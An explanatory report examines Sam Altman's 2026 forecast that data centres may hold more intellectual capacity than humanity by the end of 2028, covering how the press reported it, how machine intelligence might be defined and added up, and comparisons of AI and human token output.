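# Altman's claim that data centres may hold more intellectual capacity than humanity by the end of 2028

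## What did Altman say, and in what setting?

On 19 February 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, told an audience in New Delhi that data centres could hold more than half of the world's "intellectual capacity" by the end of 2028. He was referring to buildings full of networked computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). His forecast was unusual because it compared two totals, one inside data centres and one outside them, and he did not say what they were totals of. At the same event Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted how good a machine would become. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, might be no more than five years off, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*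 (2026).

### Models, chips and tokens

An AI model goes through two stages, training and inference, which Altman explained in March 2026 in a talk transcribed in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. During training, a very large number of chips process data for weeks or months, and the product is "just a file of numbers". During inference, chips use those numbers to answer a question someone puts to the finished model. Altman compared training to the 22 years a person might spend on an education, and inference to that person later solving a physics problem. Chips that are busy with training can't answer questions, so a count of all the chips in data centres overstates what is available for other work at any one time.

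Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. AI companies also bill by the token, as Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026) explains. Some counts cover processed tokens, which include everything a model reads and writes, and others cover only generated tokens, the ones it writes. The processed count can be much larger, because a model may read a whole contract to write one paragraph about it.

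Computing hardware is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs in a second. The figure depends on precision, which is how many binary digits the chip keeps for each number; 16 is common in AI. At that precision an H100, an AI chip designed by the American company Nvidia, manages roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. A person doing one sum a second would need about 32 million years to match one second of its work. Data centres hold many types of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. A chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three. The unit measures only speed, so a data centre's total is the same however capable the models it runs.

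An AI agent is a model session that works on a task over many steps, using tools. An agent asked for a computer program can write it, run it, read the error message and try again, for hours if necessary, whereas a chatbot writes the program and stops. One data centre can run many sessions of the same model at once, which is why people are tempted to count them like workers.

### The keynote

Altman spoke at the India AI Impact Summit, a six-day event that opened on 16 February. Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026) describes it as the largest of the four AI summits to date, with more than 500,000 recorded visits. Much of the business there concerned data centres. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged a combined $210 billion for AI and data infrastructure, according to NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026).

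Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) lists Altman's slot as 12:45 to 13:00, and he spoke for about eight minutes. In the recording on Dailymotion, he opened by complimenting his hosts, saying that more than 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week and that over a third of them were students. He also described the progress of the past year, in which AI had gone from struggling with school mathematics to doing research mathematics. About a minute in, he said that on its current trajectory OpenAI might be only a couple of years from early versions of "true superintelligence". He then said, "If we are right, by the end of 2028 ..." The news agency ANI reported the same words in The Tribune's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026). Digital Watch's transcript also matches, though it garbles several other lines of the speech.

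Altman immediately called the claim "an extraordinary statement to make" and acknowledged that "of course we could be wrong", but said it deserved serious consideration.

"If we are right" refers to Altman's forecast about superintelligence, so his claim about data centres depends on that forecast. He hedged both, saying that early superintelligence *may* be a couple of years away and that, if it is, data centres *could* hold more intellectual capacity than humanity by the end of 2028. Taken strictly, this is hard to refute, because the claim doesn't apply if superintelligence fails to arrive, and "could" allows for data centres not overtaking humanity even if it does.

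There is also a gap between the two halves of the claim, because the condition concerns how well the best systems perform, while the consequence concerns total capacity. One machine that did better research than any living scientist would not by itself have more intellectual capacity than eight billion people. Getting from the first half to the second requires a very large number of copies running at once, enough chips to run them, and some rule for adding the copies up. Altman supplied none of this. The dates also leave little time for it, since a couple of years from February 2026 is early 2028, less than a year before his deadline. In 2025 Altman had announced an internal OpenAI target for about the same time, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*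 (2025), though he did not mention it in New Delhi.

Altman explained what he meant by superintelligence with examples. Such a system would, "at some point on its development curve", run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me", or do better research than the best scientists. He expected *early versions* within a couple of years, but attached these examples to a later, undated point. So even if the early versions arrived on schedule, they might not yet be able to do those jobs.

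Most of the speech was about what should follow. Altman set out three beliefs that he said guide OpenAI. The first was that wide access to AI is the only fair and safe path, because control by one company or country could end in ruin. The second was that safety depends on society's resilience as well as the design of AI systems. For example, freely available biological models might help someone make a new pathogen, and no laboratory could defend against that alone. The third was that nobody's prediction of AI's future would turn out exactly right, so many people should have a stake in shaping it, and OpenAI would keep releasing systems step by step to give society time to adjust. Near the end, he said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, to coordinate AI policy between countries and react quickly when circumstances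 change.

Altman used the data-centre claim as a reason for urgency in a speech about policy, which may be why he spent about ten seconds on it. He did not define intellectual capacity or give a unit for it. He also did not say how he or anyone at OpenAI had arrived at the end-of-2028 date, or how likely he thought the claim was to come true. In December 2025 he had compared AI systems with people by counting tokens, but he gave no such count in the keynote.

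### How the press reported it

Press reports mostly kept Altman's "could" but often dropped his condition, "If we are right". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East began the quotation at "By the end of 2028" both in its round-up of the summit and in a separate news story, *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026). Outlook Business also left the condition out, though it reported that Altman admitted he might be wrong. The Tribune kept the condition but omitted the remark about an extraordinary statement.

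Other outlets altered the wording. Sharma (2026), in *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*, quoted Altman as saying "If our predictions hold", where the recording has "If we are right", and changed "reside" to "exist". These changes keep the sense but misquote him. On the same website, Deepali (2026), in *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028*, printed a different version as a quotation, and the headline applied his date to superintelligence instead of the balance of capacity. Rediff's *OpenAI CEO hails India's 'incredible' AI growth* (2026) lists as a key point that data centres might house more intellectual capacity "than humans", which is a subtler change. Most listeners surely understood the claim that way, but Altman said "outside of them", which also covers the considerable computing done on devices such as phones and laptops.

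The oddest version came from another Indian agency, IANS. Lokmat Times' *India to become OpenAI's biggest market soon* (2026) carried its paraphrase, in which Altman says that a massive amount of intellectual capacity is *now* concentrated in data centres and that the gap between machine intelligence and unaided human effort will keep widening. IANS did not name the event, and the other remarks it reported do not match the keynote, so Altman may well have said this elsewhere that day. The paraphrase is poor evidence that he thought data centres already held more intellectual capacity than humanity.

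### Later versions and reactions

Altman gave some of the reasoning behind his condition in an interview at a separate event, Express Adda. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* reports him saying that OpenAI's internal systems had sped up its research so much that AGI was "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off". He now expected a faster takeoff than he once had, and found this stressful. These are reasons to expect better models soon, but they have no direct bearing on how many copies of those models data centres could run.

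Altman returned to the forecast on 11 March 2026, at the Washington conference where he explained training and inference. The investment company BlackRock hosted it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reports him predicting that "cognitive capacity" inside data centres would exceed human capacity outside them, potentially by late 2028. According to TeamDay's summary of the same conversation, *Sam Altman*, he said that the term AGI had lost most of its meaning and proposed two thresholds to replace it. One was when data centres hold more cognitive capacity than the rest of the world, "maybe late 2028". The other was when chief executives, presidents and Nobel-winning scientists can no longer do their jobs without heavy use of AI. TeamDay is a weak source, and names the wrong interviewer. But Rev's transcript, which starts partway through an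 answer, opens with Altman describing "the other one" in just these terms, so the account of two thresholds is probably right.

Later in the conversation, Altman returned to the idea while discussing economic statistics. He said he could imagine a long boom in which life improves while gross domestic product (GDP), as economists now measure it, falls because everything gets cheaper. He said he did not know what the link between GDP and quality of life would mean in a world with more "intellectual capability" inside data centres than outside, and added, "maybe we're going to find out".

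Within three weeks, the wording had changed from "intellectual capacity" to "intellectual capability", while the reports used "cognitive capacity". Capability usually refers to how hard a task a system can manage, and capacity to how much work it can get through, but Altman seems to use them interchangeably. He also went from presenting the forecast as a consequence of superintelligence in New Delhi to offering it as a milestone to replace AGI in Washington, if TeamDay's report is accurate. A milestone needs a test for whether it has been reached, and neither Lichtenberg nor TeamDay reports that Altman gave one.

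Reactions to Altman's sentence are hard to find. The Tribune, Rediff and Outlook Business relayed it without asking anyone to assess it. Lichtenberg compared it to a warning from OpenAI's rival Anthropic that a cluster of AI computers would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel laureates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly spoken at the Indian summit of a coming "country of geniuses in a data center". Officials there were apparently less enthusiastic. In Hyperdimensional's *The Moving and the Still*, the American policy writer Dean Ball describes a global AI policy world that knows about such questions but chooses to deny that they matter. In Ball's paraphrase, people at the summit repeatedly told one another that frontier AI was beginning to plateau and that small models were rapidly catching up with the largest ones. If they were right about the plateau, the condition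 Altman attached to his claim would not be met.

### Altman's interest in the forecast

Altman runs a company that sells what data centres produce. He told the Washington conference that OpenAI's business would essentially be "selling tokens", and that people would buy intelligence on a meter, as they buy water or electricity. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* pointed out that his interviewer there, Adebayo Ogunlesi, sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI had just raised $110 billion, with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank as strategic partners, and Altman said it was spending heavily on infrastructure ahead of revenue. During the summit in India, the Tata group announced a data centre in partnership with OpenAI that would start at 100 megawatts and grow to a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

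Such projects need public consent as well as money. By August 2026, however, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre near them, according to *Clearly, people hate data centers* (Osmonbekov, 2026). OpenAI meanwhile kept adding projects of several gigawatts. Altman has had to defend data centres' use of resources more than once, at the Indian summit partly by saying that humans consume a lot too (Fortune, 2026).

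Altman gains if investors and governments believe his forecast, because those who expect most of the world's intellectual capacity to be in data centres by 2028 have a reason to want a share of it. That is a good reason not to accept the forecast on his word. But his interest doesn't show that the forecast is false, and he sees unreleased models and order books that outsiders do not. OpenAI's spending suggests that he believes the forecast, although much of the money comes from other people.

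## What could "intellectual capacity" mean?

"Intellectual capacity" has no agreed technical meaning. Comparing the totals for data centres and humanity therefore requires choosing a unit, a way of adding it up, and a rule for what counts on each side. Depending on these choices, data centres overtook humanity long ago or may not do so for a long time.

### Choices hidden in the phrase

Capacity usually means what something could do. By that definition, idle chips count, and so do people who are asleep, retired or in jobs far below their abilities. The alternative is to count only the work that machines and people actually do. Altman has used both ideas. In Washington he complained that OpenAI was always "capacity constrained" and, when his interviewer asked whether he meant computing power, answered "Yeah", according to Rev's transcript. In an earlier essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he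 focused on actual use, calling ChatGPT in some sense "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived" because hundreds of millions of people relied on it every day.

The total capacity of many minds is also different from the ability of the best one. A thousand competent translators get through more work than one brilliant translator, but a thousand average chess players voting on each move would probably still lose to the world champion.

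Altman's wording groups phones and laptops with people, which makes the forecast a little harder to fulfil. A comparison of machines with humans is simplest if it leaves personal devices out of both totals. Data centres also contain many servers that store email and stream films, which count as raw computing power but hardly as intellect.

A contract that a lawyer drafts with ChatGPT is harder to attribute. One could credit the model with the text it wrote and the lawyer with the instructions and corrections. Or one could credit each with the share of the work that would be lost without them. But if neither could have finished the contract alone, each gets credit for all of it, and the shares add up to 200%.

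Altman's remarks support both readings. In the keynote, according to Digital Watch's transcript, he described humanity's tools as a "collective external lattice" that lets people do what their great-great-grandparents could not, which makes AI an extension of human ability. In Washington he said the chief executive's job would become supervising "a bunch of AI", though a person would still stand behind the decisions. He expected leaders to become unable to work without heavy use of AI "a little bit" later, apparently meaning after data centres overtake humanity. If so, data centres would hold most of the world's capacity while top executives and scientists could still work without heavy use of AI. That fits capacity as potential better than capacity as work done.

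### A formula for capacity

A simple formula keeps these choices apart:

machine capacity (M) = concurrent copies × speed × hours × quality × task coverage

Concurrent copies are sessions of a model running at the same time. Speed is how fast a session works relative to a person doing the same task, and hours are how long each session runs in a week. Quality is how good its results are relative to a typical person's. Task coverage is the share of human intellectual work that the model can do to an acceptable standard. For people, speed, quality and coverage are all 1, so the human total, H, is the number of people multiplied by their weekly hours. If M is the data centres' total, their share is M/(M + H), and they overtake humanity when that share passes one half.

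Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten million sessions work ten times as fast as people, around the clock, at typical human quality, on half of all intellectual tasks. M is then 8.4 billion human-equivalent hours a week. If H covers one billion people who think for a living, at 40 hours a week each, it is 40 billion hours, and data centres have 17% of the total. If H covers all eight billion people for the 112 hours a week they are awake, it is 896 billion hours, and data centres have less than 1%. The choice of which human hours to count changes H by a factor of 22.

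Nobody can measure M directly, so people count something easier. Each of these counts catches some of the factors and misses others.

| Measure | What it captures | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Words produced | Copies, speed and hours, as actually used | Quality, task coverage, and thinking that never becomes text |
| Computing power | An upper limit on copies × speed | Hours in use, quality, task coverage |
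| Working hours of AI agents | Copies, speed and hours | Quality and task coverage, unless someone applies a discount for them |
| Share of human tasks covered | Task coverage, and quality up to a pass mark | Copies, speed and hours |

The factors also depend on the same chips, so raising one can limit another. Altman explained in Washington that a model can use more or less reasoning on a question, and that customers might someday spend billions of dollars on a single valuable problem. A data centre can run many sessions that think briefly or a few that think for a long time. Multiplying the largest possible number of copies by the highest possible quality therefore gives a total that no data centre could reach.

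Quality is the most doubtful factor. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. The objection rests on work by the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that the amounts of a quantity must be ordered from less to more and that larger amounts must consist of smaller ones, as two metres consist of two single metres. IQ scores fail this test. They place a person relative to a group's average and have no zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone with an IQ of 70.

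Comparing working time avoids part of the problem. If a session produces in one hour what a typical person needs 30 hours to produce to the same standard, the combined ratio for speed and quality is 30, and nobody has to measure the session's intelligence. The method fails for work that a typical person could never do. Most people would not arrive at a new result in theoretical physics in any number of hours, so the ratio for that work is infinite. Brock's objection therefore matters little for a count of routine work, but a lot for any total that includes superintelligence.

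### How researchers define machine intelligence

Researchers have tried to put the quality of a machine's thinking on a scale. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, including a person. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and wins money for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins were biased, an intelligent player would eventually notice and change the guess.

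The formula scores an agent, π, over every environment, μ, that a computer program could describe:

Υ(π) = sum over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can be at most 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Universal intelligence is the weighted sum of an agent's expected rewards across all computable environments. Legg and Hutter chose these weights so that the score rewards agents for following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

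An agent has to be versatile to score well. Deep Blue, IBM's top-level chess computer, would score very low because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complicated one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always makes the best possible choice given what it has seen, gets the highest score. Nobody could build AIXI, and nobody can calculate exact scores either, because no program can work out K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting those environments.

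The larger difficulty for Altman's comparison is that humans have no score. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would do in the more complex environments. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and they thought some learning algorithms might outperform it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from human abilities, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts the tests that psychologists use on humans, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Under this definition, a system is an AGI if it scores 100% across ten equally weighted abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories,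 retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got the full 10% in mathematics and in reading and writing, but only 4% in vision and 0% in storing long-term memories. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so 57% is a poor guide to what AI can do now. The unevenness of the scores matters more here than the total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores instead of relying on the sum.

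*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises this definition for specifying exactly whom it compares machines with, but faults it for leaving unclear whether performance on request is enough. A model that solves problems only when someone sets them might or might not qualify. "Capacity" is ambiguous in the same way, since a person can notice a problem without being asked. Legg and Hutter had a more basic worry about giving human tests to machines. Such tests assume that the test-taker is not just a collection of programs written to answer test questions, which is a safe assumption about a person but not about a computer.

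Neither definition gives a rule for adding up the intelligence of separate systems. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns and time isn't measured, so a faster agent scores no higher. They left out efficiency deliberately, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent. A thousand copies of one agent would each get the same score. Adding the scores would make no sense, because the weights sum to no more than 1 and so no agent can score above 1, yet two agents scoring 0.6 each would total 1.2. The formula does not depend on an agent's internal workings, so one could treat all the world's data centres as a single agent and humanity as another. But that would compare how well each handles one environment at a time, and leave out how many problems each can work on at once.

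Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with one adult, "not a superhuman aggregate" of everything that educated people collectively know and can do, and they leave economic measures to others. Two systems that each score 50% do not add up to one AGI, because if both lack long-term memory, so does the pair. Either definition might help to set the quality factor in the formula for M, but the number of copies has to come from another source.

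### Hard cases

Machines passed humanity in arithmetic speed decades ago. If all eight billion people did one sum a second, a single H100 chip would still be about 125,000 times as fast. Yet nobody concluded that most of the world's intellectual capacity had moved into machines. Instead, people stopped seeing arithmetic as a sign of intelligence. Legg and Hutter note that numerical calculation was once regarded as a hallmark of intelligence, and is now "absolutely trivial for a machine". Hendrycks and colleagues count it under speed and give it a weight of 1%.

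The formula for M goes badly wrong here. If the chip's task coverage is 1%, multiplying that by its speed advantage over one person makes a single H100 count as ten trillion people. One repair is to calculate the machines' share of each kind of task separately, then average the shares, weighted by how much of human intellectual work each kind of task makes up. Even if machines do all the arithmetic, they then gain only 1% of the total. The data centres' share can never exceed their task coverage under this method, so a crossing would need AI that can do more than half of human intellectual work, however many copies are running.

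A library holds more knowledge than any of its readers, but it takes no actions and so cannot succeed at anything. It has no speed and no working hours, so M is zero. It is disqualified because it does not act, not because it is stored text. Legg and Hutter accept that an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table of ready-made answers would be intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments.

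A switched-off model is close to a library, since it is only a file of numbers. It has no capacity if capacity means work done, but it counts if capacity means potential and there are chips available to run it. Copying the file a million times would be easy but would add no capacity, because the available chips limit how many copies can run.

A billion copies of a weak model, one that writes decent emails but loses the thread of a long argument, would produce an enormous total measured in words or hours. But no copy can follow the argument, and running more of them helps only if one occasionally succeeds by luck and someone can tell which. A single copy of a system better than every scientist, running day and night at human speed, would work 168 hours a week, about as much as four full-time employees. It might still matter more than the billion weak copies. The scoring in *A Definition of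 AGI* would not capture that system's superiority, because it stops at 100%, the level of a highly proficient adult.

### The argument behind the forecast

To get from superintelligence to a majority of the world's intellectual capacity, one needs something like these premises:

1. AI will reach superhuman quality.
2. It will run in very large numbers.
3. The copies add up.
4. The human total barely changes.

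Altman stated only the premise about quality, which requires AI to be broadly capable as well as brilliant. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the word superintelligence for AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest, whereas Altman's examples were running a company and doing research. He also told the summit that people seem "hardwired to care about other people" much more than about machines, and that in some ways a GPU, the type of chip that runs AI, would be easy to outwork. If customers want a human teacher or therapist, a better model does not extend task coverage to that work. In another respect, the premise is stronger than the conclusion requires, because enough copies of a merely competent model could in principle push M past H without superintelligence, provided they covered most kinds of work.

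Running enough copies of a model would require enough chips by the end of 2028, with enough of them free from training. Falling costs help. Altman said in Washington that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had dropped about 1,000-fold between OpenAI's first reasoning model and GPT-5.4, some 16 months later. But that figure is for a fixed level of quality, so it shows how quickly last year's model becomes cheap to run. The argument needs many copies of a model that does not exist yet and may take far more computing to run. Altman wants everyone to have "geniuses, as many as they need", and admits that OpenAI has never had enough computing power to meet demand.

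Adding up the copies makes sense only if a million of them do about a million times the useful work of one. There must be enough separate problems for them to work on, and they must not all make the same mistakes. Many people also repeat or undo one another's work, so a fair comparison has to treat people and copies alike. Much depends on the premise that copies add up. Altman wrote, in a remark Brock quotes, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount to one model's intelligence, which therefore rises slowly. Ten times as many copies would have ten times the total capacity, if their work adds up. Altman also thinks that each step in intelligence is worth far more than the last, but that is a claim about economic value, and it supports the forecast only if capacity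 means economic value.

The human total, H, is stable only under some ways of counting, even though the world's population will not change much by the end of 2028. If a person's work with AI counts as human, H rises as the models improve, and data centres have a larger total to exceed. If capacity means work done, H could fall. Altman told the summit that AI would disrupt current jobs, and people who lose intellectual work and find no more of it would drop out of the total. Data centres could then gain share without any improvement in the machines. H is most stable if it counts what people could do without AI, whether or not anyone employs them to do it.

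## Do AI systems already produce more words than people?

Two months before the New Delhi speech, Altman compared AI with humanity by the number of tokens each produces. In *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*, an interview for the Big Technology podcast, Kantrowitz (2025) asked Altman what OpenAI would do with far more computing power. Part of his answer was a thought experiment in which one AI company generates about 10 trillion tokens a day from its best models, and each of the world's eight billion people produces 20,000. Altman did not calculate humanity's total, but these figures put it at 160 trillion tokens a day, 16 times the company's output. He predicted that one company's models would overtake all of humanity, and later produce 10 times and then 100 times as much.

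Altman called the numbers "horribly rough" and the comparison in a sense silly, but he thought it gave an idea of how much of the planet's "intellectual crunching" happens in human brains and how much in artificial ones. That is close to what he said in New Delhi, so he may have had tokens in mind there too. He also pointed out that a fair comparison would count only the tokens that models write, not the others that customers consume. Most published figures include both.

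Altman returned to the subject of tokens at an event for business customers in June 2026. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month* (Sunil, 2026) reports him saying that OpenAI's heaviest user six and a half years earlier had used 100,000 tokens a month, and that this was now "about the per capita average in the world". For 8.3 billion people, that average comes to 830 trillion tokens a month. This is much too low as a world total for processed tokens, because Google alone had reported 3.2 quadrillion a month in May (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), nearly four times as much. Altman may have meant only OpenAI's tokens, or only generated ones. The second reading is barely plausible, because if models generated just a quarter of Google's tokens, Google alone would account for 800 trillion of the 830 trillion.

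### How many words do people produce?

A fuller estimate of the human side comes from Alan D. Thompson, who writes a newsletter on AI. Thompson (2026) starts with speech. In 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues put it at about 16,000 words per person per day. A replication in 2024, with 2,197 participants in 22 samples from several cultures, lowered the figure to about 13,000, with women at 13,300 and men at 12,000. Thompson adds 3,000 words for typing and other writing, then converts:

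13,000 + 3,000 = 16,000 words per person per day

16,000 words × 1.33 tokens per word × 8.3 billion people = about 176 trillion tokens per day

Only the speech figure rests on a direct study of how much people talk. The allowance for writing is Thompson's guess. The conversion rate suits English, but many other languages need more tokens for the same content. The calculation also assumes that everyone, including babies, speaks 16,000 words a day. *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026), an earlier version of the analysis, assumed 20,000 words a day and eight billion people, and arrived at 213 trillion tokens. Together with Altman's 160 trillion, this gives a range narrow enough to be useful, given that the AI totals can double within a year.

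These estimates leave out thinking, and people think far more than they talk. If silent thought runs at 380 words a minute, well over twice the pace of ordinary speech, a person who thinks like this for eight hours a day produces 182,000 words, and humanity produces about 2 quadrillion tokens. Over sixteen waking hours, humanity would produce 4 quadrillion, more than 20 times Thompson's total. But the rate is an assumption, because nobody can record inner speech, and much thought is not in words.

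There is still a good reason to count people's thoughts as well as their speech, because a reasoning model's generated tokens include its intermediate steps as well as its answer. The model writes out these steps before it answers, and they are often many times longer than the answer.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister offer a way to check the estimate for thought. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, whether someone is typing, talking or playing a video game. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For example, a fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second, and each letter of English carries roughly one bit because readers can usually guess it from the letters before it.

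Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second is equivalent to 120 words a minute. Thought at 380 words a minute would need more than 30 bits a second, so either the assumed thinking speed is too high or inner speech is very repetitive. If all 8.3 billion people processed information at 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day, they would produce about 1.3 quadrillion tokens' worth daily. That is a third of the higher estimate for silent thought, but more than seven times what people say and write.

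Zheng and Meister also estimated that the senses take in around a billion bits a second. If a count included what people see and hear as well as what machines read, one person would be credited with the equivalent of more than 250 million tokens every second, far more than any data centre. Hardly anyone would accept that as a measure of intellect, but it shows how much the comparison changes when input is counted for only one side.

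### How much text do AI systems handle?

AI companies publish token counts irregularly, usually at product launches or when they report earnings. The larger recent figures, converted to a daily rate, are these:

| Whose tokens | Date | Trillion tokens a day | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI company, probably OpenAI | December 2025 | 10 | Generated |
| China, all companies | March 2026 | 140 | Processed |
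| Google, all services | May 2026 | 107 | Processed |
| ByteDance, Doubao models | June 2026 | 180 | Processed |
| Google, developers' traffic only | October 2026 | 46 | Processed |

The rows overlap, so they do not add up to a world total. The Chinese figure includes ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which by June was handling more than the whole country had in March. Thompson collected the Chinese total and Google's May figure. The ByteDance number comes from Tan Dai, president of its cloud business, Volcano Engine. In *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), the newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times) reports him saying that use of Doubao had grown 1,500-fold in two years and more than 10-fold in the last one. The newspaper lists video generation as one cause. ByteDance's figure therefore overstates how much text its models handle, because the conversion of three quarters of a word per token does not apply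 to video.

Google's October figure covers only its API, the channel through which other companies' software calls its models. The API was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, 40% more than three months earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). In April the rate was 16 billion. If the rest of Google's traffic also doubled after April, the company was processing more than 200 trillion tokens a day by autumn, but search and email may not have grown as fast as developers' use. One new model, Gemini 4 Neon, reached 100 trillion API tokens by 4 December, less than three weeks after its launch (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens*).

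OpenAI's and Microsoft's output is harder to estimate. Altman spoke in December 2025 of "an AI company" and didn't name his own, but the number fits OpenAI's earlier disclosures, which Thompson lists. GPT-3 generated about 6 billion tokens a day in March 2021, and a single small model, GPT-4o mini, processed more than 200 billion a day in July 2024. Microsoft reports some of its growth in billing credits. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, relays that agents on Microsoft's programming site GitHub more than doubled their use of credits in the quarter to September 2026. Outsiders can't add that to the count without knowing how many tokens a credit buys.

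### Why most processed tokens are old text

A model keeps no memory of its own between requests. When an AI agent works on a program, the software around the model therefore sends it everything relevant so far: the instructions, descriptions of the tools, the files it has opened and whatever it has already written. The model writes a short command. The software runs the command, adds the result to the earlier text and sends it all back, so the earlier text is counted again in every round.

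Rereading adds up quickly. An agent might start with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, then work for 100 rounds, each adding 400 tokens of its own writing and 600 tokens of results. By the end, the accumulated text is 120,000 tokens long, about the length of a book, but the model has processed nearly 7 million tokens and written 40,000 of them. It read the other 99% or more, and nearly all of that was text it had read before.

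Recomputing all this would be wasteful, so data centres keep a cache of the model's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. In the next round, the chips load those calculations and do the full work only for the new text. Tokens whose calculations are loaded from the cache are called cached tokens. They still take up memory, and the model still uses them as it writes, but they need much less computation than new tokens.

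Real sessions look much like the invented one. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, built a test of AI hardware from 393 records of programming sessions at their own research firm, SemiAnalysis. When they replayed the sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and the median reply had 413 tokens. More than 95% of the input could come from the cache. One firm's programmers are a poor sample of all AI use, and a request for a poem can be much shorter than the reply. But Quilici and colleagues say that agent work now dominates commercial AI traffic. If so, output is probably a shrinking share of the world's tokens.

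That undermines the usual method of estimating generated tokens. Where a company gives only a total, Thompson assumes that models generated a quarter of it. He considers that share typical of chat but acknowledges that programming agents read proportionally more. He checks the assumption by comparing about 300 trillion generated tokens a month, a figure derived from Altman's remark, with the 1.3 quadrillion tokens that Google reported processing in October 2025. The ratio is close to a quarter, but it divides one company's output by another company's total, so it is weak evidence about either company.

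### Has the crossing happened?

Google's and ByteDance's totals from May and June 2026 add up to 287 trillion processed tokens a day. At Thompson's ratio, models wrote about 72 trillion of them. At the ratio in the SemiAnalysis sessions they wrote little more than 1 trillion, which is surely too low for two companies with enormous chatbot and search audiences. The comparisons come out as follows:

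| AI tokens | Human words | AI total in mid-2026, two companies (trillion a day) | Human total (trillion a day) | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processed | Speech and writing | 287 | 176 | Yes, by May 2026 |
| Processed | Speech, writing and listening | 287 | At least 320 | Unclear |
| Generated | Speech and writing | 72, if models write a quarter | 176 | Possibly, in late 2026 |
| Generated | All thought | 72, if models write a quarter | 1,300 to 4,000 | No |

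Machines are clearly ahead in the first comparison. The Chinese total for March and Google's for May together came to 247 trillion, without counting any other American company. By June, ByteDance's total alone was slightly above Thompson's human total, though below his earlier one. However, this comparison counts everything that machines read and write but only what people say and write.

The comparison is fairer if it also counts what people hear. If every spoken word has just one listener, the human total rises to about 320 trillion tokens, excluding anything people read or hear on television. Google and ByteDance's combined total was slightly below that in mid-2026. The total for all AI companies may well have been above it, but a realistic allowance for reading would raise the human total further.

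Altman considered it fair to compare the tokens that models generate with what people produce, but this comparison is the hardest to settle. Thompson projected that all AI models together would pass the human total by June 2026, and that a single company would do so by January 2027. His first date looks slightly early on the mid-2026 figures, since the two companies were at about 40% of the human total and the rest of the industry would have had to supply more than 100 trillion tokens a day. If both companies have kept growing at their recent pace and their models still write a quarter of the tokens they process, they would have passed the human total around the end of 2026. If agents have pushed the written share down to a few per cent, they are still some way from passing it. Only the companies know which is right, and a breakdown of their totals into tokens read and tokens written would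 settle the question.

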